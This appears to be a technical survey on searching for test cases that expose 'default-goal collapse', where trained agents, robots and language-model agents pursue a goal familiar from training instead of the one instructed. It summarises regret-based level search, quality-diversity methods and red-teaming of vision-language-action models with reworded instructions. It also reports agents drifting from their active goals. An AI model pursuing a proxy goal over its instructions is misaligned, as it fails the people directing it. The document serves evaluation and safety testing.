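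The generator also has to account for the default goal, which ATLAS does not represent. For the maze agent, whose default is the same across all of training, the tester can adapt the task-conditioned sampler so that every level contains both the red ball and the green key. For a robot whose default depends on the scene, level-conditioned sampling fits better, because a familiar scene already includes its default. The tester keeps the scene and samples a different goal from the objects in it, as Fang and colleagues did by hand.

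The solver then runs twice on each pair, first to find a route to the key that avoids the ball, then to find a route to the ball that avoids the key. If both routes exist within the time limit, the agent can choose either object. A second reward machine, written for the default goal, can run alongside the first and record whether the agent reached the ball instead of the key. The checks must run again after every edit, since an edit can swap in any of the 889 facts or wall off an object. The generator should also compare each pair with the training record to confirm that the pair was held out. This needs no new technology, but no published study appears to have combined these steps.

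A goal that is reachable at the start can become unreachable later. In one of the hand-designed ATLAS problems, the agent must face a square other than the one behind a locked blue door, and unlocking that door makes the problem impossible. An agent pursuing its default goal might likewise use up the only key it needed. This failure still counts as collapse, because the agent could have succeeded by choosing differently at the start.

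Filtering for solvability also changes which goals remain. In a room with one random object, "go to a key" is six times as likely to be solvable as "go to a green key", because a key of any colour will do. A search that starts from whatever passes the filter will therefore test vague goals more often than specific ones. Vague goals are poor tests of collapse because the default object is more likely to satisfy them. The tester can avoid this imbalance by fixing in advance how many tests each goal gets. The same filter might also create a default goal in an agent trained with ATLAS by making easily satisfied goals more common in training, though nobody appears to have checked.

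### Rewording a goal is different from changing it

Robots usually receive goals in ordinary language, which has no built-in test of what is possible or what counts as success. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model that takes both images and text, a picture of the robot's workspace and a short task name such as "turn_off_light". They asked it for instructions that a person might give and that would challenge the robot. The robot tried each instruction in simulation, and the method added those it failed to the prompt as examples, so that the next batch resembled them. To keep the instructions varied, the method generated five batches at a time and kept the most diverse one.

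On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of 27 manipulation tasks, the robot policy 3D-Diffuser succeeded in 90% of trials with the benchmark's own instructions and 53% with generated ones. On RLBench, another benchmark, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA, from which OpenVLA-OFT derives, picked up a Coke can in 76.0% of trials when told "Pick the opened Coke can" and in 30.8% with generated instructions. Some of these were quite ordinary, such as "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can".

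Karnik and colleagues define a feasible instruction as one that can be carried out in the scene and falls within the tasks the robot trained on. But they enforce this only through the picture and the task name in the prompt, and no program checks the result. Their list of the hardest instructions includes "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" under the task "push_into_drawer", which omits the pushing. If the benchmark scored it by whether an object ended up in the drawer, a robot that did exactly as told would have failed. Elsewhere they discuss a nearly identical sentence as an instruction for opening a drawer, so the listing may be a mistake. A tester still needs to confirm that the success check matches the instruction.

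Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, tried to keep the instructions closer to what people would ask for. Their method, Q-DIG, searches for instructions in eight styles, including slang, rare vocabulary and needless step-by-step detail. Given the scene, GPT-4o rewrites an existing instruction in a chosen style. The robot tries the result several times, and the program stores the highest-scoring instruction for each style. The score is the robot's success rate times its failure rate, the same formula as learnability. An instruction that always fails therefore scores zero, and Srikanth and colleagues regard constant failure as a likely sign of unrealistic wording.

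The generated instructions filled 97.2% of the available styles on LIBERO, compared with 32.5% for Karnik and colleagues' method. Forty people ranked them as the most human-like of three sets. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 63.9% of trials and pi-0.5 in 67.5% on instructions from Q-DIG, while both exceeded 96% on the original wording. The failures partly carried over to a physical robot. It pushed a Coke can successfully in nine of ten trials with the original instruction, and four reworded instructions led to zero, eight, five and ten successes in ten trials each. A related search in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (2026) reduced average success from 93.33% to 5.85%.

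These searches find real weaknesses, but rewording a scene's usual goal cannot reveal collapse. If the robot picks up the soup by default, then "pick up the soup" and "kindly retrieve the soup" both ask for what it would do anyway. A robot that ignores its instructions would pass every rewording test and look unusually robust. Srikanth and colleagues found that models solved the tasks in one LIBERO suite from the image alone, so they used the Goal suite, whose shared scene does not reveal the task. To reveal collapse, the instruction must ask for something other than the default, such as picking up the tomato sauce.

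A reworded instruction could still expose collapse in a scene with several trained goals. If an odd rewording of "turn on the stove" led the robot to put the bowl on the plate, it would have fallen back on a different trained task. Q-DIG scores only whether the robot completed the instructed task, so this failure would get the same score as a missed grasp.

Rewording the usual instruction is still useful as a control, because a new goal often comes with unfamiliar words and the robot may fail because of them. If the robot trained on "pick up the soup and put it in the basket", the new instruction should replace only "soup". Where that isn't possible, the tester can also give the usual goal in the same unfamiliar style as the new one. If the robot completes the reworded usual goal but still pursues that goal when asked for something new, the problem is probably the change of goal rather than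 the wording.

A program can generate changed goals by choosing a formal goal first and writing the instruction afterwards. For each scene, it can list every combination of a movable object and a place to put it, remove the combination used in training, check with a scripted controller that the rest can be reached, and fill in a sentence template. The instruction and the success check then come from the same entry, which avoids the mismatch that Chen and colleagues found in LIBERO-PRO. A vision-language model can suggest goals that such a list would miss, but each suggestion needs its own success check, which takes more work to write than the instruction. This approach combines existing techniques, but no published search appears to have used it to look for collapse.

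### Building levels from the agent's own failures

A generator can also use an agent's failures to decide which levels to build. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, do this for agents whose goal is to find a category of object, such as a mug, in a simulated house. Their system, WEDGE, first runs the frozen agent on a set of test houses and gives measurements from 15 successes and 15 failures to a language model, which proposes a feature that might explain the difference and writes a short program to compute it. One feature is the share of the shortest route that the agent must travel before the target comes into view.

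WEDGE keeps a feature only if the agent's success rate differs enough between the third of houses with the lowest values of that feature and the third with the highest, and if the feature improves predictions of success beyond the features already kept. For Uni-NaVid, a navigation agent trained on scans of real buildings, the success rate differed by 37.3 percentage points depending on how much of the route was out of sight. WEDGE then moves the target, changes the agent's starting position or generates a new house to produce more cases in the range where the agent does worse. It discards cases with no valid path to the target or with the object in a place that cannot support it.

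Finally, the agent attempts each remaining case five times, and WEDGE keeps those with two or three successes. For one agent, WEDGE kept 668 of 4,215 cases. Further training on the 668 raised the agent's success rate from 82.1% to 85.4%, while training on all 4,215 raised it to 84.4%. Finding the same number of hard object placements without the features took 42,000 runs instead of 21,000.

A tester could reuse most of this procedure but not the final filter, which selects cases that help an agent learn. An agent that reaches its goal in only 10% of runs because it usually goes to its default has about an 8% chance of getting the two or three successes out of five that the filter requires. The filter would therefore discard more than nine in ten of the clearest collapses. The features also mostly describe difficulty. When a target is hidden around several corners, an agent can fail even when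 it is trying to find it, so such levels mainly reveal inability. WEDGE measures whether the agent found the target, and a search for collapse would also need to record where it stopped. The search could then give the language model measurements such as the distance to the nearest object from a category common in training. If success dropped sharply when such an object was nearby, the tester would have good reason to build more houses like that.

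Changing the layout while keeping the instruction fixed can draw a robot to the wrong object without showing default-goal collapse. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a hazardous or fragile object to familiar LIBERO scenes and repeatedly moved it towards the places where the gripper had passed or closed. When a move would have made objects overlap or the scene physically collapse, the program halved the distance until the scene was valid. In some sets of scenes, the models went for the added object and almost never completed the task. These failures do not show default-goal collapse, because the added object was not the goal that the robot had learned in that scene, and the program had deliberately put it in the arm's way. A test of default-goal collapse should leave the object of the trained task in place and ask for a different one.

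### Language-model agents

Language-model agents, which use software tools or act in text environments, also receive goals in words, and researchers now generate environments for them automatically. *AutoEnv* (2025) reports on 100 generated environments, of which 90.0% ran without errors. Of those, 96.7% produced valid levels, and 74.7% of the environments with valid levels passed a reliability check that compares different models' results. Overall, 65.0% survived, at an average cost of about $4. A generator for goal tests would face the same losses before any check for a default goal. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which tests command-line agents, notes that an arbitrary change to the environment may make a task impossible, leave the agent's usual strategy working, or allow a trivial workaround. The last two also matter for collapse, because a changed level that still rewards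 the old behaviour cannot expose it.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to both generate scenarios automatically and measure how often a language-model agent reverts to a goal familiar from training. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) comes close on generation, with a program that writes a story, supporting evidence such as emails and logs, and a set of possible actions, then checks and corrects the result. But its stories make the agent choose between efficiency and safety, so an agent that chooses wrongly has not necessarily returned to a familiar goal.

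Other studies measure something closer to reversion in scenarios designed by hand. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), an agent managing investments is told first to reduce emissions and then to maximise profit. Most models drifted from the active goal, and in a longer version only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to perfect adherence within ten steps of the switch. An earlier study, *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), asked agents about their goal after a similar switch, and those that had drifted usually described a mixture of the old and new goals. In both studies the old goal came from earlier in the task, not from training, so the results concern how models handle a change of instructions.

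*Align While Search* (2025) tested fine-tuned agents on finding objects that had been moved to new places in houses with a familiar room layout. In 84.5% of searches, the agents visited the rooms in the same order as in training. They were still looking for the right object, so they repeated a familiar routine instead of pursuing a familiar goal.

The closest match is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which placed a language-model agent in small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. In other grids the key was useless, but it still drew the agent. The researchers conjecture that the model may have learned from games and similar material that keys bring progress, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. They designed the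 grids themselves, but a program could test the conjecture by varying the position of the useless key, replacing it with other objects, and measuring how far the agent goes out of its way for each one. The program could also confirm that every detour was unnecessary, because the shortest path to the goal is easy to compute in such grids.

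## Searching layouts for high regret

A competent agent passes most of the test cases that remain after a filter removes the unsolvable ones. Researchers in unsupervised environment design face a similar problem when they look for levels worth training on, and a search for collapse can borrow their methods for finding high-regret levels. Those methods are designed for an agent that learns from each level they find, so a tester has to change several parts of them to examine an agent that has finished training.

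### A game between a level designer and an agent

Adversarial environment design treats training as a game between an agent and a designer. The designer creates levels by choosing features that the environment leaves open, such as the positions of the walls, the starting square and the goal. The designer tries to maximize the agent's regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable return, while the agent tries to minimize it. The designer therefore gains only from solvable mazes that the agent handles badly.

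Dennis and colleagues proved what follows if the game settles at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. The agent then has a minimax-regret policy, whose worst regret over all levels is as small as possible:

π* = arg min over π of [ max over θ of G(π; θ) ].

They also worked out when such a policy is useful. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the classes. If some policy succeeds in every solvable level, minimax regret selects a policy that does so. Training for average return doesn't guarantee this, because a policy can fail in every level of a rare kind and lose little on average.

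### PAIRED, prioritized level replay and ACCEL

Dennis and colleagues played this game with a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). It trains three neural networks: the designer, the agent itself (the protagonist) and a second agent on the designer's side (the antagonist). Each round has four steps:

1. The designer builds a maze one object at a time, placing the starting square, then the goal, then the walls.
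2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret from the difference between the antagonist's and the protagonist's returns.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the designer and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

Agents earn slightly more reward for solving a maze faster, so the designer earns the most from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. Such mazes are also useful for testing, because failures in shorter mazes are easier to interpret. On two difficult hand-made mazes, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained on random mazes never reached it.

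The designer is hard to train because it gets its reward only after placing the last wall. It can also exploit accidental differences between the two agents. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) tried PAIRED on a car-racing game, and it often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better.

Prioritized level replay has no trained designer. A random generator proposes levels, and a program keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer of fixed size. In each round, the program chooses at random between exploring and replaying. If it explores, the agent attempts new levels, and the program scores them and stores any that beat the lowest scores in the buffer. If it replays, the agent trains on levels drawn from the buffer, and the program updates their scores. It draws level i with probability

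P(i) = (1 − τ) · P_score(i) + τ · P_stale(i).

P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the highest-scoring level has rank 1 and β controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring levels. P_stale is proportional to the time since the program last drew the level, and τ sets the balance between the two. The staleness term is included because old scores become unreliable as the agent changes.

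The original version, *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) by Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, scored a level by the size of the errors in the agent's predictions of its own return. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues replaced this score with estimates of regret. They also trained the agent only on levels from the buffer, and no longer on fresh random ones. They used theory to explain why less training data can help. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share p of training levels is chosen to maximise regret, the worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the optimum by up to 2(1 − p). When half the training levels are random, that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway.

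In a large space of levels, random proposals rarely produce useful ones. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ACCEL, a method that adds an editing step. After each replay, ACCEL makes a few random changes to the replayed levels, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. The agent attempts the edited copies without learning from them, and ACCEL stores those with high regret. In the paper's maze experiment, ACCEL started from empty rooms and built up complicated mazes. Its agents solved nearly all of the unfamiliar test mazes, while agents trained with the next best method, prioritized level replay, solved fewer than 80%.

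ACCEL assumes that regret changes smoothly as a level is edited, so a level a few edits away from a high-regret level probably has high regret too. If that holds, ACCEL can find many high-regret levels by editing one.

### Running the search on a frozen agent

A tester can keep ACCEL's loop and remove the learning. The adaptation below also adds a goal to each test case, a solver to supply the best achievable success rate, and a score equal to regret multiplied by the default-goal rate.

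```
given: frozen agent π, generator, edit function, solver,
       archive size K, runs per test m, edits per child n, budget of runs

fill the archive with K solvable test cases from the generator,
       and score each one as below
while runs remain:
    with probability 0.1:
        child ← new test case from the generator
    otherwise:
        parent ← draw from the archive, with weight 1/rank
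        child  ← copy of parent after n random edits
    if the solver finds no route to the instructed goal,
       or no route to the default goal:
        discard child and start the loop again
    b ← best achievable success rate on child, from the solver
    run π on child m times, with no learning
    s ← share of runs that reach the instructed goal
    d ← share of runs that end at the default goal instead
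    score ← (b − s) × d
    if score > lowest score in the archive:
        replace that lowest case with child

run π again on every archived case with fresh random seeds,
       and report only the new scores
```

Without d, the procedure searches only for regret. Its edits can change the level, the goal or both, as in ATLAS. The last step guards against cases that entered the archive only because the agent had an unusually bad set of runs.

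A series of edits can gradually build up a failure in the hypothetical maze agent. Suppose that in the first level the green key is close by and the red ball is far away, and the agent reaches the key in 90% of runs and ends at the ball in 10%. With b equal to 1, the score is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. An edit moves the ball next to the starting square, so the agent ends at the ball in 40% of runs and the score rises to 0.16. A second edit puts a wall in front of the key, which raises the share to 90% and the score to 0.81. But if neither edit alone changed the agent's behaviour, a level with only one of them would still score 0.01, and the search would have to find both changes together without a rise in score to guide it. Whether collapse builds up gradually probably varies between agents, and nobody appears to have measured it.

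When the agent is frozen, scores no longer go out of date, so the staleness term is unnecessary. The tester can use the runs that would have refreshed old scores to repeat promising cases and reduce noise, and draws from the archive only to select parents for editing.

A larger change is that a frozen agent never fixes its mistakes. In training, the agent learns to solve a level, the level's regret falls, and other levels replace it in the buffer. Here the agent keeps failing the same level, so the archive can fill with near-copies of one failure. The settings used in training make this worse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used β = 0.1, which makes the top-ranked level 1,024 times as likely to be drawn by score as the second. The pseudocode uses β = 1, which makes it twice as likely.

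Regret estimates based on a level's best past return can also stop working when the agent is frozen. In training, that return may come from an earlier version of the agent, perhaps one that had not yet settled on the default goal. A frozen agent has no earlier versions, and if it and the maze are both deterministic, every run on a level has the same return and the estimated regret is always zero. A tester without a solver could instead train an antagonist, as in PAIRED, on the designer's levels while keeping the protagonist fixed. The antagonist provides a reference from outside the agent, but the tester must again train two networks.

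The frozen search otherwise takes little compute. Training runs in the two simpler mazes of that study used 200 million steps and took 40 to 80 minutes on a single GPU. The same number of steps without learning would allow about 1.56 million runs of 128 steps, or ten runs on each of 156,000 test cases. If collapse occurs in one valid case in a thousand, random sampling would find around 150 examples, and editing would hardly be necessary. If it occurs in one case in a million, random sampling would probably find none.

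### Why regret should expose a wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, provides the best evidence that a regret search finds levels where an agent pursues the wrong goal. They consider an agent with one true goal and a proxy goal that usually requires the same behaviour. The proxy serves as the default goal.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training on it never discourages the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return on the true goal. For example, a mouse whose proxy is "go to the top-left corner" behaves optimally when the cheese is in that corner. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse may go to the corner and stay there.

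This definition is too loose for a collapse test. If walls seal off the corner but not the cheese, every policy does equally well on the proxy, even one that avoids the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. The second solver check in the pseudocode removes such levels.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the share of distinguishing levels in training is α, and training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return. If α ≤ ε, training might stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. The proof constructs such a policy, which does as well as the best policy on the non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is at most α below the best.

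If 1% of training levels separate the goals, ignoring the true goal lowers average return by at most 0.01. But if 95% of levels in deployment are distinguishing with C = 0.9, the same policy's average return falls more than 0.855 short of the optimum. The theorem shows only that the training objective permits such a policy. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

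The second theorem concerns minimax regret. A policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any distribution of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. The proof has two steps:

- Average regret over any distribution cannot exceed the regret in the worst level.
- A policy that observes the whole level can in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.

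A mouse that always ignores the cheese has regret of almost 1 in at least one level, so it cannot be within 0.01 of minimax regret.

The guarantee weakens when its assumptions fail. If the designer only gets within η of the highest regret, the bound becomes ε + η, so a designer that can miss by 0.3 still allows a serious failure. If the agent sees only part of the environment, the bound gains another term for regret that no policy could avoid. The reward must also remain correct in the rare levels.

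A frozen agent will not move towards a minimax-regret policy, but the first step of the proof still applies to it. If the highest regret in the level space is 0.05, the agent loses at most 0.05 on average under any distribution of those levels. A real search cannot establish this bound, because the highest regret it finds may be far below the true maximum.

### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse in 13-by-13 mazes with randomly placed walls. They set the share of distinguishing levels in the random generator to 0%, 100% and values between 0.001% and 10%, then tested the trained agents on 256 distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training stopped producing agents that pursued the proxy.

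| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

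Below these shares, the agents still did well on the usual levels and scored highly on the proxy in the distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills but used them for the wrong goal. More training helped a little. In the dish maze, agents that had misgeneralised with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

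The researchers compared ordinary training with prioritized level replay and ACCEL. The latter two measured regret with either an exact solver or an estimate from the agent's past returns. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods avoided the proxy when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. In all three mazes, with one exception, the designer picked distinguishing levels more often than the generator supplied them. If the share of distinguishing levels seen in training decides the outcome, the designer in the corner maze must have raised that share roughly tenfold.

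ACCEL with the exact solver was the most robust combination, avoiding the proxy in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. At the lowest such share, the training settings imply that the generator produced only about 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million in a run of 200 million steps. ACCEL then made copies of the few it found by editing them. A search against a frozen agent would also depend on copying rare finds, but no agent would learn from them.

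One variation suggests that this selection works however strong the agent's bias is. In the dish maze, the agent's input contains six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which makes the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of each, all the methods were fairly robust. Adding copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents, but the designer over-sampled distinguishing levels about as much as before, since regret depends on what the agent does, whatever the reason for it.

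The researchers also ran a small exhaustive test on trained agents, fixing one wall layout and one starting square and putting the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn. Agents trained with the stronger methods succeeded in more positions, but some still did badly in others.

### Where the search failed

Keys and Chests was the exception. With regret estimated from past returns, ACCEL did worse there than ordinary training, and the designer did not over-sample distinguishing levels. Those levels contain only three chests, so the agent rarely earns a high return by luck. If it wastes time collecting keys and always opens one chest when it could have opened three, its best past return equals its average, so its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is almost 2. The usual levels have ten chests, so lucky runs are more common and the estimate is higher. The faulty estimate hurt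 ACCEL more than plain replay, probably because ACCEL's edits multiply the levels with high estimated regret. With the exact solver, ACCEL did well in the same maze.

The choice of edits can also keep the search from finding distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL made twelve random edits to each level. These moved walls and the starting square but left the cheese on its dish, so they could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one. So when the generator supplied no distinguishing levels, the agents learned the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let the last edit move the cheese to a random position, and the buffer filled with distinguishing levels even though the generator supplied none.

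In another variant, the last edit made a level distinguishing only as often as the generator did. When the generator made 1% of levels distinguishing, about 99% of the copies of a distinguishing level became ordinary levels. This variant did worse than the one that preserved the type. A tester therefore needs an edit that can move or replace the instructed goal separately from the default, and most edits should keep the two apart once they are separated.

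### From one trained goal to a frozen agent with many goals

The agents in these experiments had one fixed goal, received no instruction, and were still learning while the designer searched. Using the same search on a frozen goal-conditioned agent is an extrapolation, and some parts of it are more likely to hold than others.

Level selection should carry over best. At any point in training, the program scores levels against the current agent, which is in effect a frozen policy. If that policy ignores its goal, distinguishing levels have high regret whether or not the agent later learns from them.

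The experiments are less informative about what share of high-regret cases would be collapse. The mice were good at navigating mazes, and the researchers had given them a single proxy to learn. A goal-conditioned agent can fail an unfamiliar instruction for many reasons besides collapse, so collapse may account for a smaller share of its high-regret cases.

Cases are also rare for different reasons in the mazes and with a goal-conditioned agent. In the mazes, the generator seldom made levels that separated the two goals, and a mouse that had learned the proxy failed in most of them. With a goal-conditioned agent, the tester can separate the goals at will by asking for the green key in a room that also contains a red ball. The rare cases are those where the particular agent being tested turns to the ball. The mazes do not show whether editing can find these cases, because the edits there produced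 more levels of a kind that the researchers had defined in advance. The blind spots in the corner maze are more similar, but the researchers found them by trying every position.

### Errors in the regret estimate

In large environments with no solver, the search can only be as good as its estimate of regret. Most regret-based methods use either MaxMC, which compares the agent's best past return with its predictions, or positive value loss, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still lists both as the typical choices. Positive value loss averages the moments when a run goes better than the agent predicted:

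PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(A_t, 0), with A_t = Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k and δ_t = r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t).

T is the length of the run, r_t is the reward at step t, V(o_t) is the agent's prediction of its future return, γ is the discount factor, and λ controls how much later prediction errors count in the sum. The prediction error δ_t is positive when the outcome is better than the agent predicted.

Positive value loss and MaxMC would both rank an easy level above one where a frozen agent collapses every time. Suppose the agent walks to the red ball while predicting success. Its prediction stays close to 1 and drops to 0 at the end. Positive value loss counts this large negative error as zero, and MaxMC subtracts a prediction near 1 from a best past return of 0, giving about −1. If the agent correctly predicts failure, both scores are zero. An easy level where the agent expects 0.95 and earns 1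 scores slightly above zero on both.

The score from *Prioritized Level Replay* uses the size of the error and ignores its sign, so it would be high for the confident collapse. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues abandoned it because it does not generally measure regret and can favour policies with erratic results. Neither objection matters much when the agent is frozen and a solver has removed the impossible levels, so this older score may suit a tester better. It would still miss collapse in an agent that expects to fail.

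The regret estimates also performed poorly in experiments on learning agents. *No Regrets* found that MaxMC rose slightly with success, and that positive value loss was only weakly related to learnability and so noisy that it often favoured levels the agent had already mastered. The tests used a simulated wheeled robot that senses nearby obstacles with a laser scanner. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts its return badly because it sees so little of the level.

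A score closer to true regret did much better in the same environment. The researchers scored each level by the agent's failure rate and allowed only solvable levels, which comes close to true regret when the outcome is success or failure. Agents trained this way matched the best method in the study, both on hand-made levels and on the levels where each agent did worst. The same score performed poorly when the researchers allowed unsolvable levels. A frozen search with a solvability filter would score levels in almost exactly the way that worked.

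The best method in that study draws 5,000 random levels, runs the current agent on all of them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. This simple procedure beat ACCEL and prioritized level replay in most of the comparisons. A tester should therefore run random sampling with the same budget alongside any editing search, to check whether editing finds more collapses.

### Convergence, and regret that no agent can avoid

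The early guarantees hold only if the game reaches equilibrium, and nothing ensured that it would. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* points out that when designer and agent are both neural networks, training can be unstable and is unlikely to settle. It replaces the designer with a list of probabilities y, one for each level in a fixed set, and adds a bonus for spreading them out:

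maximise over y: Σ_i y_i s_i − α Σ_i y_i log y_i,

where s_i is the score of level i and α is now the weight of the bonus. With a much faster learning rate for the designer than for the agent, some version of the agent during training comes close to a point where small changes no longer help. The proof needs a fixed list of levels, and the version used in most of the experiments replaces levels as it goes. With exact regret, it clearly beat the other methods on the worst levels of a standard maze benchmark. In a harder environment with no solver, it improved on earlier methods only when it used learnability as the score.

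When the agent is frozen, the scores do not change, so instability between two learners is no longer a concern and the designer's problem has a direct solution: y_i is proportional to exp(s_i/α). With α = 0.1, a case that scores 0.85 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one that scores 0.05. But the formula only weights levels already on the list, and the tester still has to find the high-scoring ones.

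Even with a perfect measure of regret, the search can settle on useless levels. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so guessing earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. A regret-maximising designer ends up choosing only the T-mazes, half the time each, and the agent stops learning to solve the ordinary ones. The paper calls this regret stagnation.

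The remedy is to run the game in rounds. After each round settles, the method freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels chosen so far, then starts a new game on the remaining levels, until it has covered them all. In experiments where much of the regret was unavoidable, it significantly outperformed standard regret-based training.

A tester can adapt this to a frozen agent by removing each group of levels once the search finds it, then searching the rest. Once the T-mazes are removed, a collapse with a regret of 0.85 can reach the top of the archive. The tester needs a rule for deciding which levels belong to the same group, and a rule that is too broad could remove undiscovered collapses along with the unavoidable failures.

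## Searching for many different failures at once

A search against a frozen agent can fill its archive with near-copies of one failure, and a tester can remove each group of copies by hand only after recognising it. Quality-diversity search avoids this by defining kinds of test case before the search begins and keeping the best one of each kind.

### How a search gets stuck on one failure

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) searched for failures at a simulated crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians. A program controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the cars' sensors, and it was rewarded most for likely sequences of events that ended in a collision or near-collision. All 25 failures it returned were of one type, in which the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian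 walked up to it. The car could not have prevented this.

They then rewarded each new failure for differing from those already found. To measure the difference, they cut each path into the same number of segments and averaged the distance between the centres of matching segments. With the same number of search steps, the program found 15 failures of the old type, plus four in which the leading car braked too little and six in which the second car followed too closely.

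Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, found a more extreme case. DreamTest learns from an agent's training log to predict how a test would unfold, so a search can score thousands of candidates before running 50 of them in the simulator. Here, the agent drove a simulated car using camera images. When a genetic algorithm mutated failures recorded during training, the agent failed an average of 36.8 of the 50 tests, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of recorded failures. The other 3.8 covered only about one cluster of similar behaviour. Ranking 3,000 fresh random roads with the same predictor found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters.

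Editing known failures sometimes finds more new failures than ranking random candidates. The study also tested a goal-conditioned agent that parks a car in whichever slot it is given. For this agent, hill climbing from recorded failures found 14.5 new failures, while ranking random candidates found 6.6. The count includes every collision and every failure to park, so we can't tell from it whether the car ever headed for a slot that was common in training.

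### MAP-Elites step by step

The standard quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced for problems such as designing robots. The tester chooses a score and a few features, which are measurable properties along which the results should vary. For the maze agent, the features might be the walking distance from the start to the green key and the distance from the start to the red ball. The tester divides each feature into bands, and every combination of bands is a cell. The algorithm then works as follows:

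1. Generate some random test cases, run the agent on each, and measure the scores and features.
2. Put each test case in the cell that matches its features. If two fall in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
3. Choose an occupied cell at random, copy its test case and mutate the copy, for example by moving a wall or an object.
4. Run the agent on the copy and measure its score and features again.
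5. Store the copy if its cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring case. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 3.

MAP-Elites changes two lines of the frozen search described earlier. It chooses parents uniformly instead of favoring high-scoring ones, and a new case competes only with the case already in its own cell instead of replacing the worst one anywhere in the archive.

Suppose a level with the ball three steps from the start and the key twelve steps away scores 0.81. A copy with one extra wall scores 0.78 and falls in the same cell, so the algorithm discards it. Another copy has the ball nine steps away and scores 0.30, but its cell is empty, so the algorithm keeps it. Further edits to that copy may produce a level where the agent reliably walks to a distant ball. A search that kept only high scores might never have reached that level.

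Mouret and Clune saw this happen when they traced the ancestors of the final solutions in one experiment. Most solutions had a parent in a nearby cell, but over many generations the lines of descent often crossed large parts of the map. Favouring some parents over others does not always help. They tried several rules, including favouring cells with empty neighbours, and saw no improvement in preliminary tests. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues' *From Admission to Retention* (2026) reports that, for a simulated arm and two walking robots, a moderate preference for promising parents did as well as choosing parents uniformly, and a strong preference did worse.

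Searching for diverse failures can produce weaker ones, because the algorithm spreads its runs over many cells. In an early experiment on designing soft robots, MAP-Elites filled far more of a 128-by-128 map than two ordinary evolutionary algorithms did, but its designs fell further short of the best known design for their cells. A tester who only wants the single worst failure may do better with an ordinary search.

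### MADRID: 160 ball positions and 51 reference policies

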